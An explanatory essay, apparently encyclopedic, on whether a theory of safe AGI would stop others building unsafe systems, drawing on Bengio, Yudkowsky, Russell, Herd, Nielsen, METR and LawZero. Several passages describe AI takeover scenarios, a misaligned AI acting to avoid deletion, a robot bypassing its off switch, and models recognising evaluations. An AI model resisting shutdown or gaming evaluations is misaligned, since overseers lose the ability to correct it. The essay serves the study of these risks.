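# Can a theory of safe artificial general intelligence prevent the building of unsafe systems?

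## What a theory of safe AI would be, and what the question assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at almost any cognitive task. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost any such task. Several companies are trying to build both, and since the early 2000s a field of research, now usually called AI safety, has looked for ways to do it without catastrophe. Most of that research concerns systems whose builders want them to be safe. A separate question is whether, if researchers learned how to build safe AGI, that knowledge would keep other people from building unsafe AGI by mistake, as an experiment or on purpose.

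The answer depends a good deal on what "safe" and "unsafe" mean. An *aligned* system reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, and a *misaligned* one pursues something else. An *unsafe* system is one that could cause a catastrophe and is either misaligned or aligned to someone who wants catastrophic harm. Alignment is a relation between a system and the people whose wishes it serves, so even a perfectly aligned system is unsafe if it could cause a catastrophe and serves a terrorist group that wants one.

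The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, makes a similar distinction in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He uses "rogue AIs" to mean powerful systems that would carry out harmful goals, whether or not any human intended the outcome.

These definitions all concern what a system can do, and none mentions consciousness or "true" intelligence. A system could also be dangerous before it reaches full AGI. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, points out that a system matching the best humans at AI research alone could run continuously as hundreds of thousands of copies, which could then build something far more capable.

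### What the question grants

*Safe design theory* is knowledge of how to build AGI that does not cause catastrophe, together with good reason to believe that it works. A company that built a harmless AGI by luck and could not explain why it was harmless would not have such a theory.

Asking whether such a theory would prevent unsafe systems means assuming that AGI is possible, that a safe version is possible, that somebody understands how to make one, and that they understand it before an unsafe system has done its damage. If people would still build unsafe systems under these generous assumptions, then technical research is not enough even when it succeeds, and work on the remaining problem cannot wait for the theory.

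The question doesn't specify whether the theory is public or kept secret by one company, or whether the safe design costs a little more than the unsafe one or ten times more. It also doesn't specify whether there are three *builders* or three thousand, where a builder is any company, state, group or person able to develop or modify an advanced AI system. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* includes a poll question for experts about the probability that within ten years, without major changes in society or regulation, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford. Someone who thinks that likely should expect a great many builders, and therefore many more chances for one of them to ignore the theory or get it wrong.

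### From friendly AI to Bengio's two problems

Early writers on the subject did not sharply separate the theory of safe AI from the prevention of unsafe AI. In a 2008 book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term *friendly AI* for systems that would reliably benefit people, sorted strategies by whether they needed the cooperation of everyone, a majority, or only one capable group. Yudkowsky thought strategies that needed everyone were unworkable because a single defector could wreck them. The research institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded hoped that one capable group would build a friendly system first. If that system quickly outgrew every rival, what later teams did would hardly matter.

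Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called the technical half the control problem and treated rivalry between projects as a separate danger. Teams in a race have a reason to spend less on safety, and a solution to the control problem does no good in a project that doesn't use it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed machines that stay uncertain about human preferences and learn them from human behaviour. He also recognized that criminals and hostile states would have reasons to get around any such design. He worried more that they would lose control of badly built systems than that their schemes would succeed.

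In 2023, Bengio argued in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that people could learn to make a superintelligence safe and still have no clear way to stop others from building one that might go rogue. About a year later, Bengio divided the subject into two problems. The *alignment and control problem* is how to make an AGI or superintelligence behave as its developers intend and not turn against humans. The *coordination problem*, which Bengio also calls the politics of AI, is how to keep any person, company or government from abusing such a system, and how to avoid accidental loss of control anywhere on the planet. The question of what a theory of safe design would prevent assumes that people have solved the first problem but not the second.

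Bengio argues that if humanity solved the coordination problem perfectly, solving alignment would not be "an absolute necessity", because everyone could refrain from any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AGI. He also argues that solving alignment would not remove the need for coordination, because even if somebody knew how to control a superintelligence, the institutions to stop people from abusing it would still be missing.

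Part of this asymmetry comes from how the two cases are defined. Perfect coordination means that everybody complies, while a solution to alignment means only that somebody knows how to build a safe system. The theory would also prevent unsafe systems if every builder used the safe design correctly and for decent ends, but universal use would itself require coordination. So the comparison shows that only the behaviour of all builders can rule out unsafe systems, but it does not show that politics matters more than science.

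Perfect coordination without alignment also has drawbacks. It keeps people safe by leaving AGI unbuilt, but Bengio expects the large benefits, in health for instance, only if both problems are solved. It also requires some science, because people who agree to avoid risky experiments must be able to tell which ones are risky, or else ban a much wider class of experiments to be sure. Bengio does not expect perfect coordination, because humanity is "not a single mind but billions of them" and the companies and countries involved are racing.

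### Four strengths of theory

People who talk about what happens "once alignment is solved" can have very different achievements in mind. At least four are worth separating:

1. An *existence proof* shows that safe AGI can exist, without showing how to build it.
2. A *working recipe* tells a competent builder how to make a safe system.
3. A *competitive recipe* does the same, and the result is as cheap and capable as the unsafe alternative.
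4. An *outside test* lets people who did not build a system tell whether it is safe.

In some blocks of flats, tenants charge electric bicycles overnight. The lithium batteries occasionally catch fire, and one bad fire can destroy the whole building, including the flats of tenants who chose their batteries carefully.

Now a chemist proves that a battery pack that cannot burn is physically possible. The proof doesn't change any battery in the building, so the risk of fire tonight is the same as it was last night. It does have indirect effects, since manufacturers can no longer pass fires off as an unavoidable part of electric bicycles, and investors have a reason to fund the search for such a pack.

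Next an engineer publishes a working recipe for a fireproof battery pack, which costs twice as much as an ordinary one and carries a bicycle half as far. Careful manufacturers start making it and nervous tenants buy it, but the courier on the third floor, who rides ten hours a day, does not. The extra money and the lost range are a *safety cost*. For AI, this is the money, time or capability that a builder gives up by using the safe design. AI researchers often call it the alignment tax.

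Suppose a better engineer then makes a fireproof pack with the same price and range as the ordinary one. The courier switches without thinking about fire. This is a large gain, because the safe recipe no longer reaches only people who care about safety. Some batteries can still burn, though. One factory has botched the recipe without noticing, and a tenant has kept an old pack. A hobbyist rebuilds packs from scavenged cells to get more speed, and there is an arsonist in the city.

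With an outside test, such as a cheap handheld meter, the landlord can check every battery pack at the front door. The test can identify unsafe packs whether they are badly made, old or built by hobbyists, and the factory can use it to catch its own mistakes before shipping. An arsonist will try to avoid the test by using another entrance. Even when the test finds an unsafe pack, someone must have the right to refuse entry and the means to enforce it, which is a coordination problem that engineering can't solve.

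Each stronger theory prevents more than the one before, but they could arrive in a different order. A good meter might come on the market while fireproof packs still cost double. The landlord could then ban the dangerous packs, and the courier would have to pay more for a safe one. Cheap safe designs and good tests can therefore partly substitute for each other. When the safe design costs nothing extra, there is less to enforce, and when it costs a lot, a test at least makes enforcement possible. Neither does much to stop someone who wants to start a fire and builds packs in private.

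An outside test for AGI is much harder to build than a fire meter for batteries, because a capable AI system, unlike a battery, might recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

### What exists in December 2026

No safe design theory exists at any of these four strengths. Nobody has proved that safe AGI is possible, let alone published a method for building it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", and says even that is generous. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. AI companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model better behaved or only taught it to do well on the benchmark.

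Instead of a theory, companies have a body of evidence and a judgement about it. One example is the *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, completed in August. Its section on misalignment builds a case from eight main claims. One is that the models covered are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that shows itself across most situations and that staff have not noticed. The report supports this claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the details of how the company trained these models, and direct assessment of their alignment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger verdict depends on combining them, which helps only to the extent that they would not all fail together. A model good at hiding its aims could undermine the evidence from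 its predecessors and the direct assessment at once. Anthropic lists a related limitation, that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though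 it redacted nothing. Limited capability will stop being a reason for comfort as models improve, so a theory of safe design would have to supply a reason that still holds for more capable models.

METR had already reviewed one such case, an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) judged that risk very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak.

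An outside test is just as far off. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's. The company explained that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. This may be the best arrangement available, but it works only for companies that agree to let evaluators in.

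### Five answers

People who grant that a theory of safe design is possible still disagree about what it would prevent. Some say it would not prevent unsafe systems, since a builder could still botch the design, ignore it or want to do harm. Advocates of safety by design reply that a good enough safe design would displace the unsafe ones, because builders would have little reason to use anything else. Others would rely on the first safe system to perform a *pivotal act*, a single large action that keeps anyone else from building unsafe AGI. A fourth group favours laws, treaties and control over advanced chips to limit who can build such systems at all. The last group assumes that somebody will eventually build an unsafe system, and concentrates on defences that would keep the damage survivable.

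## The argument that knowing a safe design does not stop unsafe ones

A safe design theory would tell people how to build one kind of system and leave them free to build another. In an article on Bengio's idea of an AGI with no goals of its own, Global News observed that the danger returns as soon as one country, one company or even one person builds a model that breaks the rules. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

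1. The knowledge that lets people build safe AGI also helps them build unsafe AGI.
2. Many builders can put that knowledge to use.
3. Some of them will omit, botch or alter the part that makes the system safe.
4. A single failure can be catastrophic.
5. Nothing intervenes in time.

If all five are true, a catastrophe happens however good the theory is. None of them is obviously true.

Whether safety knowledge also helps unsafe builders depends on whether they can remove the safety measures and keep the capability. Bengio thinks that safe and useful AI is possible if designers respect certain guidelines, such as limiting a system's agency, meaning its capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world. A builder who wants an autonomous system can ignore that guideline and use the rest. Present safeguards can also be removed. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites work by the biologist Kevin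 Esvelt and colleagues on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. For a few hundred dollars, they retrained it to be far more helpful to someone trying to make pandemic agents. A future theory might work differently. If the same mechanism made a system both safe and capable, a builder could not remove the safety without losing the capability.

The premise about many builders holds only if they have the means as well as the knowledge. Secrecy is a poor way to contain knowledge. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recall that until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works. Then the staff of a magazine, the *Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it, but its readers did not go on to build hydrogen bombs. Nielsen tells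 a similar story about Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer. Taylor remarked on how simple a nuclear bomb could be, which prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get. Advanced chips might limit who can build AGI in the same way, for as long as they stay scarce.

Even with a known safe design, some builders will probably get the safety part wrong, and a few are enough to produce unsafe systems. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the example of Chernobyl. People already knew how to control a nuclear chain reaction, but the accident happened because the staff did not follow best practices. Byrnes concludes that technical researchers cannot solve noncompliance alone, though they can help by making good practice "maximally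 idiot-proof, and minimally expensive". In a statement to the US Senate, Bengio warned that well-meaning developers might also unintentionally leave vulnerabilities that malicious people could exploit.

The last two premises are that an unsafe AGI would be strong enough to cause a catastrophe even if safe systems of equal or greater strength already existed, and that governments, rival companies and those safe systems would all fail to stop it in time.

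### How small risks add up

Suppose that *n* builders each make an AGI, and that each has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with it. Each avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*. If the risks are independent, so that one builder's luck has no bearing on another's, the probability that all of them avoid catastrophe is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore

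1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 50, the total risk is about 39%. To keep it below 1%, each of the fifty builders would have to reduce its own risk to about 1 in 5,000.

The number *p* combines several of the premises. Suppose a builder has a 10% chance of getting the safe part wrong, the faulty system has a 50% chance of being strong enough to cause a catastrophe, and there is then a 20% chance that nobody stops it. Multiplying these gives a *p* of 1%. The figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured any of them.

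Independence is a doubtful assumption because builders who follow the same published theory also share its mistakes. Suppose experts think the theory is equally likely to be sound or to have a hidden flaw. If it is sound, *p* is 0 for every builder, and if it is flawed, *p* is 2% for every builder. The average risk per builder is still 1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe among fifty builders is half of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 32%.

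| Number of builders | Risk of 1% each, independent | Risk of 0 for all or 2% for all, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |

With five builders, independent and shared risks give similar results. As the number of builders grows, the chance that at least one fails approaches 100% if the risks are independent, but levels off at 50% if the risk is shared, because half the time there is no flaw to find. The common claim that somebody is bound to fail, given enough builders, follows only if the risk per builder is definitely above zero and stays there.

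Shared uncertainty also lets people learn from experience. If fifty builders succeed safely, the probability that the theory is flawed falls from 50% to about 27%. If everyone already knew that each builder's independent risk was 1%, the fifty-first builder would learn nothing from fifty successes.

The formula also treats all builders as equally careful. If 49 careful builders each have a 0.1% risk of causing a catastrophe and one reckless builder has a 30% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 33%. If all 50 are then given a perfect theory and only the reckless builder ignores it, the careful builders' risk falls to zero, but the overall chance is still 30%.

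### When the most optimistic builder decides

Even a builder who isn't reckless could launch a dangerous system. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a group of well-meaning people can do something harmful that most of them oppose, an effect they call the *unilateralist's curse*. In their model, each of *N* agents decides whether to undertake an initiative that any one of them could carry out alone. All of them care only about the common good, so each wants to go ahead only if the initiative's true value is positive. But each agent sees only an estimate, which is the true value plus a random error, and acts if that estimate is above zero.

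Suppose the true value is −1, so the initiative is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single agent has about a 16% chance of mistaking the initiative for a good one. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. No agent is biased, and the average of their estimates tends to be close to the truth. But the group acts if the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the same effect at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

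AI companies could face this problem whenever each judges separately whether a system is safe enough to launch. The model fits this case imperfectly because it assumes that the outcome does not depend on who acts, whereas a careful company's AGI might be safer than a careless one's. The curse applies more exactly to decisions such as publishing a dangerous method, where the result is much the same whoever does it.

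A theory of safe design could weaken the curse by making the estimates more accurate, but this helps much less when there are many builders. In the same model, halving the typical error cuts the chance of a harmful launch among five agents from 58% to about 11%. Among fifty agents, the chance is 68% even with the smaller error.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that agents can avoid the curse by changing how they decide. Each agent can ask what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably, and require a higher estimate before acting, or the agents can vote. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the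 work. Such remedies work only if people are willing to hold back even when they feel sure they should act.

The curse also works in reverse when an initiative needs everyone's consent. If every signatory must ratify a treaty before it takes effect, the signatory that judges it least favourably decides the outcome. So even if all the other builders think a system is too dangerous, one builder can launch it, and one state can block an agreement to stop it.

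Bostrom and colleagues concede, as an objection to their own advice, that it is not clear more conformity would have been good in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its criticism mainly on this concession. However, the historical record is a weak guide to AGI because it consists of mistakes that people survived. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, but Australia survived. If some mistakes with AGI are irreversible and global, a good average record for people who act alone offers little reassurance.

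### Catching up with a safe leader

Yudkowsky adds a time limit to the argument. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, hosted by his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Most are about how hard alignment is, but points 4 and 5 would matter even if one team succeeded at it.

Yudkowsky argues in point 4 that humanity can't just decide not to build AGI, because powerful chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He writes that two years after the leading builder becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If every powerful builder held back, weaker ones would still gain that ability later, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth.

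Point 5 is that building a system that is safe because it is weak solves nothing. Yudkowsky says that a sponge is very safe, but building one "does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later".

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. He believes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. A safe design theory would be something like that textbook. It would answer most of the technical points in *AGI Ruin*, but not these two.

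Point 4 depends on the figures of two years and five builders, which Yudkowsky states without deriving. If catching up took twenty years, the leader and everyone else would have much more time to prepare. Point 5 is convincing about sponges, but it does not apply to a safe system as strong as anything its rivals could build. In point 6, Yudkowsky accepts that such a system could prevent unsafe ones, provided its owners use it to stop everybody else from building them.

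This pessimism is about what happens once the technology has spread further, and it does not depend on the leaders being careless. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said that at least some of the top people at companies such as DeepMind and Anthropic seemed likely to prefer coordinating to destroying the world.

### Would builders choose the safe design?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects the first AGI to be unsafe for what he presents as a statistical reason. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that most AI projects put no resources into avoiding harmful side effects, so the first AGI will be "essentially randomly drawn from the set of easiest to make AGIs". He adds that safe designs, if any exist, are a tiny minority of the infinitely many possible ones. The claim that there are infinitely many comes from *The Universe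 of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014), which treats every possible mind as a piece of software.

But we cannot infer which design people will build from the number of possible designs. There are infinitely many ways to arrange steel across a river, and almost all of them would collapse. Most bridges stand because engineers do not choose among these at random. AI builders do not choose at random either, but copy what has worked for others and then modify it.

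Developers sometimes copy safety techniques from one another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Nielsen recounts that Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s to align AI, and that it later played a crucial part in the launch of ChatGPT by making the chatbot far more polite. The technique caught on because it made a better product. Copying can spread flaws just as easily, so it is more realistic to assume that developers share risks than that their risks are independent.

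Yampolskiy's argument is stronger where he says that unsafe designs are "easiest to make". If an unsafe design is easier to make than a safe one, builders in a hurry will probably reach it first, even if designs are not picked at random. Yampolskiy thinks it is easier because capability and control trade off against each other, and uncontrolled designs may outcompete the rest. A good enough theory could reduce the extra difficulty of building a safe design. Yampolskiy doubts that such a theory is possible and argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, but anyone who grants that a safe design exists has already set that part of his case aside.

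Nielsen gives a different reason to expect builders to depart from the safe design. The goal to "understand reality as deeply as possible" is simple, and a system's success can be tested against reality. An aligned system also needs guardrails, and people disagree about where to put them. Armies, open-source groups and idealists who value truth for its own sake would each draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in a different place from a consumer company. They can also reuse the techniques for making a restrained system to make a less restrained one. Nielsen concludes that unrestricted systems are inherently far easier to build than aligned ones, and that alignment is "intrinsically an unstable situation, ripe for proliferation". *Proliferation* here means that more builders gain the ability to build or run advanced AI.

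Much of this depends on what "aligned" means. The guardrails Nielsen has in mind are mostly refusals to help with dangerous requests. An army that removed them would still want a system that followed the army's orders, and such a system would be aligned with the army. The asymmetry is therefore a good reason to expect systems that will help with almost anything, including a catastrophe if their owner wants one. It is a weaker reason to expect builders to discard whatever keeps a system under their control, since they all have an interest in keeping that control.

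Nielsen also argues that alignment research can increase the danger by making AI more attractive to customers and governments. This brings in money and speeds up the race, while the institutions that might contain dangerous technologies develop more slowly. In the formula, a theory could lower the risk per builder but raise the number of builders. If it halved the risk from 1% to 0.5% but tripled the number from 50 to 150, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from 39% to 53%. Whether a real theory would have that effect depends on the unknown number of builders that safety concerns are now holding back.

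### If every system obeys its owner

The scenario that best fits the question, from *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024), assumes that alignment is already solved. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow human orders, partly because that is easier than giving them good values and partly because the people in charge like power. Herd also expects AI to improve slowly enough that no early AGI could easily stop all the others. Its owners would have to hack rival projects to sabotage them, then monitor the world for new ones. This might fail or lead to nuclear war, so they would probably hesitate, and more people would acquire AGIs capable of *recursive self-improvement*, in which each improved version can build a better one.

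In this argument, one owner sooner or later tells an AGI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, improve itself and take over. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off at peace. The game has only one round, so nobody can punish an attacker afterwards, and whoever attacks first probably wins. The unsafe system does what its owner intends, so a theory of alignment does nothing to prevent it.

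A commenter on Herd's post pointed out a tension in this scenario. If the first attack wins, then an early AGI could also have won, so stopping everyone else was not too difficult. If stopping everyone else is too difficult, then a later attacker can't do it either, and new rivals will keep appearing. Herd replied that the same capabilities do serve both purposes, but that decent people will hesitate to risk mass destruction while ruthless people will not. This answers the objection but changes the scenario, because if decent owners prefer peace as long as others keep it, they are not in a true prisoner's dilemma. The outcome looks more like the unilateralist's curse, except that the most ruthless owner decides for everyone instead of the most optimistic.

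The scenario also depends on what kind of war AGIs would fight. Herd cites an analysis by Eli Tyre, in which a pre-emptive act is needed only under two conditions. Conflict must favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and the decisive weapons must be cheap or easy to develop and deploy quietly. Tyre considers these assumptions very reasonable, but they concern technologies that do not exist yet. The precedent of nuclear weapons is partly reassuring, because the world has so far survived a standoff among nine nuclear powers. Herd thinks a handful of AGIs under a few governments might also be survivable, though not indefinitely.

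After discussing the post with readers, Herd changed part of the forecast. Herd now thought the danger was so obvious that the first groups to control an AGI would probably try to stop its spread, even at some risk. Herd hopes they would declare a global moratorium, share the benefits widely to win over other governments, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. If that is right, the original argument's last premise, that nothing would intervene in time, is false.

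### When an unsafe system is too weak to matter

Yudkowsky and Herd both imagine an attacker that the rest of the world can't resist, but an unsafe system might act much earlier. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why a misaligned AI might act while it is still no stronger than humanity. It might expect its developers to replace it within months and prefer a small chance of success to certain deletion. It might also want something more modest than control of the world, or overestimate itself.

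Failures like these would do limited damage and warn people. They would also lower *p*, since a faulty system would be less likely to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky would answer that people can learn only from failures they survive, and that some problems may not appear until a system is already too dangerous. Early failures would make a catastrophe less likely only if they were similar enough to later ones for builders to learn from them, and if builders acted on what they learned.

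A system's strength also depends on the defenses it faces. A system that could cripple an unprepared country's power grid might achieve nothing against a country with well-defended networks. Nielsen makes a similar point about fire, which anyone can start for free. Society lives with fire because it spends an enormous amount on protection, most of which goes unseen. In the United States in 2014, protection cost about $273 billion and fire losses came to $55 billion. Nielsen points out that making safe matches would not have been enough, and there may be technologies far more destructive than fire.

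### Which premise each reply denies

People who favour safety by design argue that too few builders would leave out the safe part to matter. A commenter on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that if one company's AGI does only what the company wants, another company can sell an AGI that does what the customer wants, and customers will buy that one. The commenter concludes that making sure somebody builds the good product is more robust than trying to stop anyone from building the bad one. A stronger version of the position also holds that the safe part cannot be removed.

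People who would use the first safe system for a pivotal act accept that others would still build unsafe ones if left alone. But they argue that the first system's owners would intervene in time, before the number of builders grew.

Supporters of laws, treaties and control over chips deny that many builders will be able to use the knowledge. Some want no builder to be able to use it for now. *The Problem*, for example, calls on governments to halt development of the technology altogether.

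Advocates of damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an unsafe system can do once it exists, argue that a single failure need not be catastrophic. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which a superintelligence takes over within a few years. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

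## The case for safety by design

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. As engineers came to understand structures better, the failure rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites these figures to argue that advanced AI needs theory as well as testing. The figures also suggest that a good theory can change what a whole industry builds. Bridge builders needed little persuading to use the theory, since hardly anyone wants an unsafe bridge.

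A system is *safe by design* if its safety follows from how it is built and does not depend on checks added afterwards. People who favour this approach expect safety to become an ordinary part of building AI, as it is of building bridges. A misaligned AGI is a bad product even for a selfish owner, because it doesn't reliably do what the owner asks and might kill everyone, including the owner. If a safe design costs about the same as an unsafe one, companies, armies and hobbyists all have a reason to use it. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* adds that economic incentives would favour rigorous standards early on, because one bad failure could damage the whole industry.

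Even partial adoption would greatly reduce the risk. Suppose again that there are fifty builders, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If forty-five of them switched to a perfectly safe design, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall from 39% to about 5%.

But even modern bridges sometimes collapse. If fifty of them each have an independent 0.4% chance of collapsing in a decade, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. People accept this risk because a collapse destroys only one bridge. With AGI, a single failure could be catastrophic, so it may not be enough for the safe design to become popular. Some advocates therefore also want machines that refuse to run any program without a proof of safety.

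### Machines that are unsure what people want

Most AI research gives a machine a fixed objective and then makes the machine better at achieving it. Russell thinks this is a mistake. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), he compared it to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. A capable machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

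Russell's alternative, as in *Human Compatible*, is a machine that stays unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, explains why this uncertainty matters. In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human what it plans and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but only the human knows how much the action is worth. In the version of the game in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), this value is first set at random, and the robot knows the probabilities but not the result.

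Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

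Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human makes the wrong choice with some fixed probability, whether the action is good or bad. The table shows how high that probability can be before waiting stops being the robot's best option. The stakes are still +10 and −20, but the robot's confidence varies.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Human error rate at which waiting stops being best |
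|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

The more certain the robot is that its action is good, the less human error is needed to make bypassing its off switch the better choice. This is sensible when the robot is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is confidently wrong about what people want would also ignore adults who were right to switch it off. The design therefore needs a machine that stays uncertain about the right things for as long as it can be wrong about them, and the off-switch game doesn't include a method for building one. Russell told the Carnegie Council that he did not know whether the approach was the final solution, but that it was a step in the right direction.

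Even a perfect version of this design would not stop people from building unsafe machines, because nobody has to use it. *Interview with Stuart Russell* credits Russell with calling this the "Dr. Evil" problem. A villain could give a machine a fixed, harmful objective. He could also keep the off-switch design and put himself in the place of the human. The +10 and −20 would then measure what the action is worth to him, and the robot would defer to him. Russell intends the machine to take everybody's preferences into account, but whoever builds it decides whose preferences count. He lists the preferences of evil people among the open research problems.

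In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell admits that he has no solution to the problem of people building unsafe AI. He expects rules for beneficial AI to be hard to enforce, and points to "our lack of success in containing malware". He notes that people in the novels *Erewhon* and *Dune* solve the problem by banning all intelligent machines. He hopes that if institutions ever get malware under control, they will be able to control AI with something less drastic than a ban. Malware is a discouraging precedent for the idea that good designs displace bad ones, because people have kept writing viruses even though programmers have always known how to write harmless programs.

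### A predictor without goals

Another way to make a machine safe is to give it no goals. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing a design called *Scientist AI*. Its core is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

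Ordinary chatbots learn by imitating human text and then by earning approval for their answers. LawZero thinks both steps can produce goals that nobody intended, so it changes both. First, the training data distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the Predictor can learn why people write threats and lies without learning to write them itself. Second, training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a property that LawZero calls *consequence-invariance*. Without this property, the Predictor could learn to make its predictions come true, like a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly. The Predictor can still forecast what its answers would cause.

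The Predictor also serves as a guardrail. Before the surrounding software releases an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of harms the designers have listed. Suppose a user asks whether a procedure would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the software withholds it. LawZero wants to use the same check on other companies' AI systems and block any actions that look too dangerous.

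In July 2026, LawZero published a safety case for the Predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues. A safety case, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains, sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. LawZero's argument is mostly mathematical, and it addresses the worry that training could happen to produce a Predictor that hides dangers from its own guardrail.

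To do serious harm, such a Predictor would have to underestimate risk on many related questions in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues argue that only a tiny fraction of all possible Predictors with about the same training score would make this pattern of mistakes. Training could raise that fraction, but by at most some factor *C*. If *R* is the largest such fraction at any training score, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. For example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

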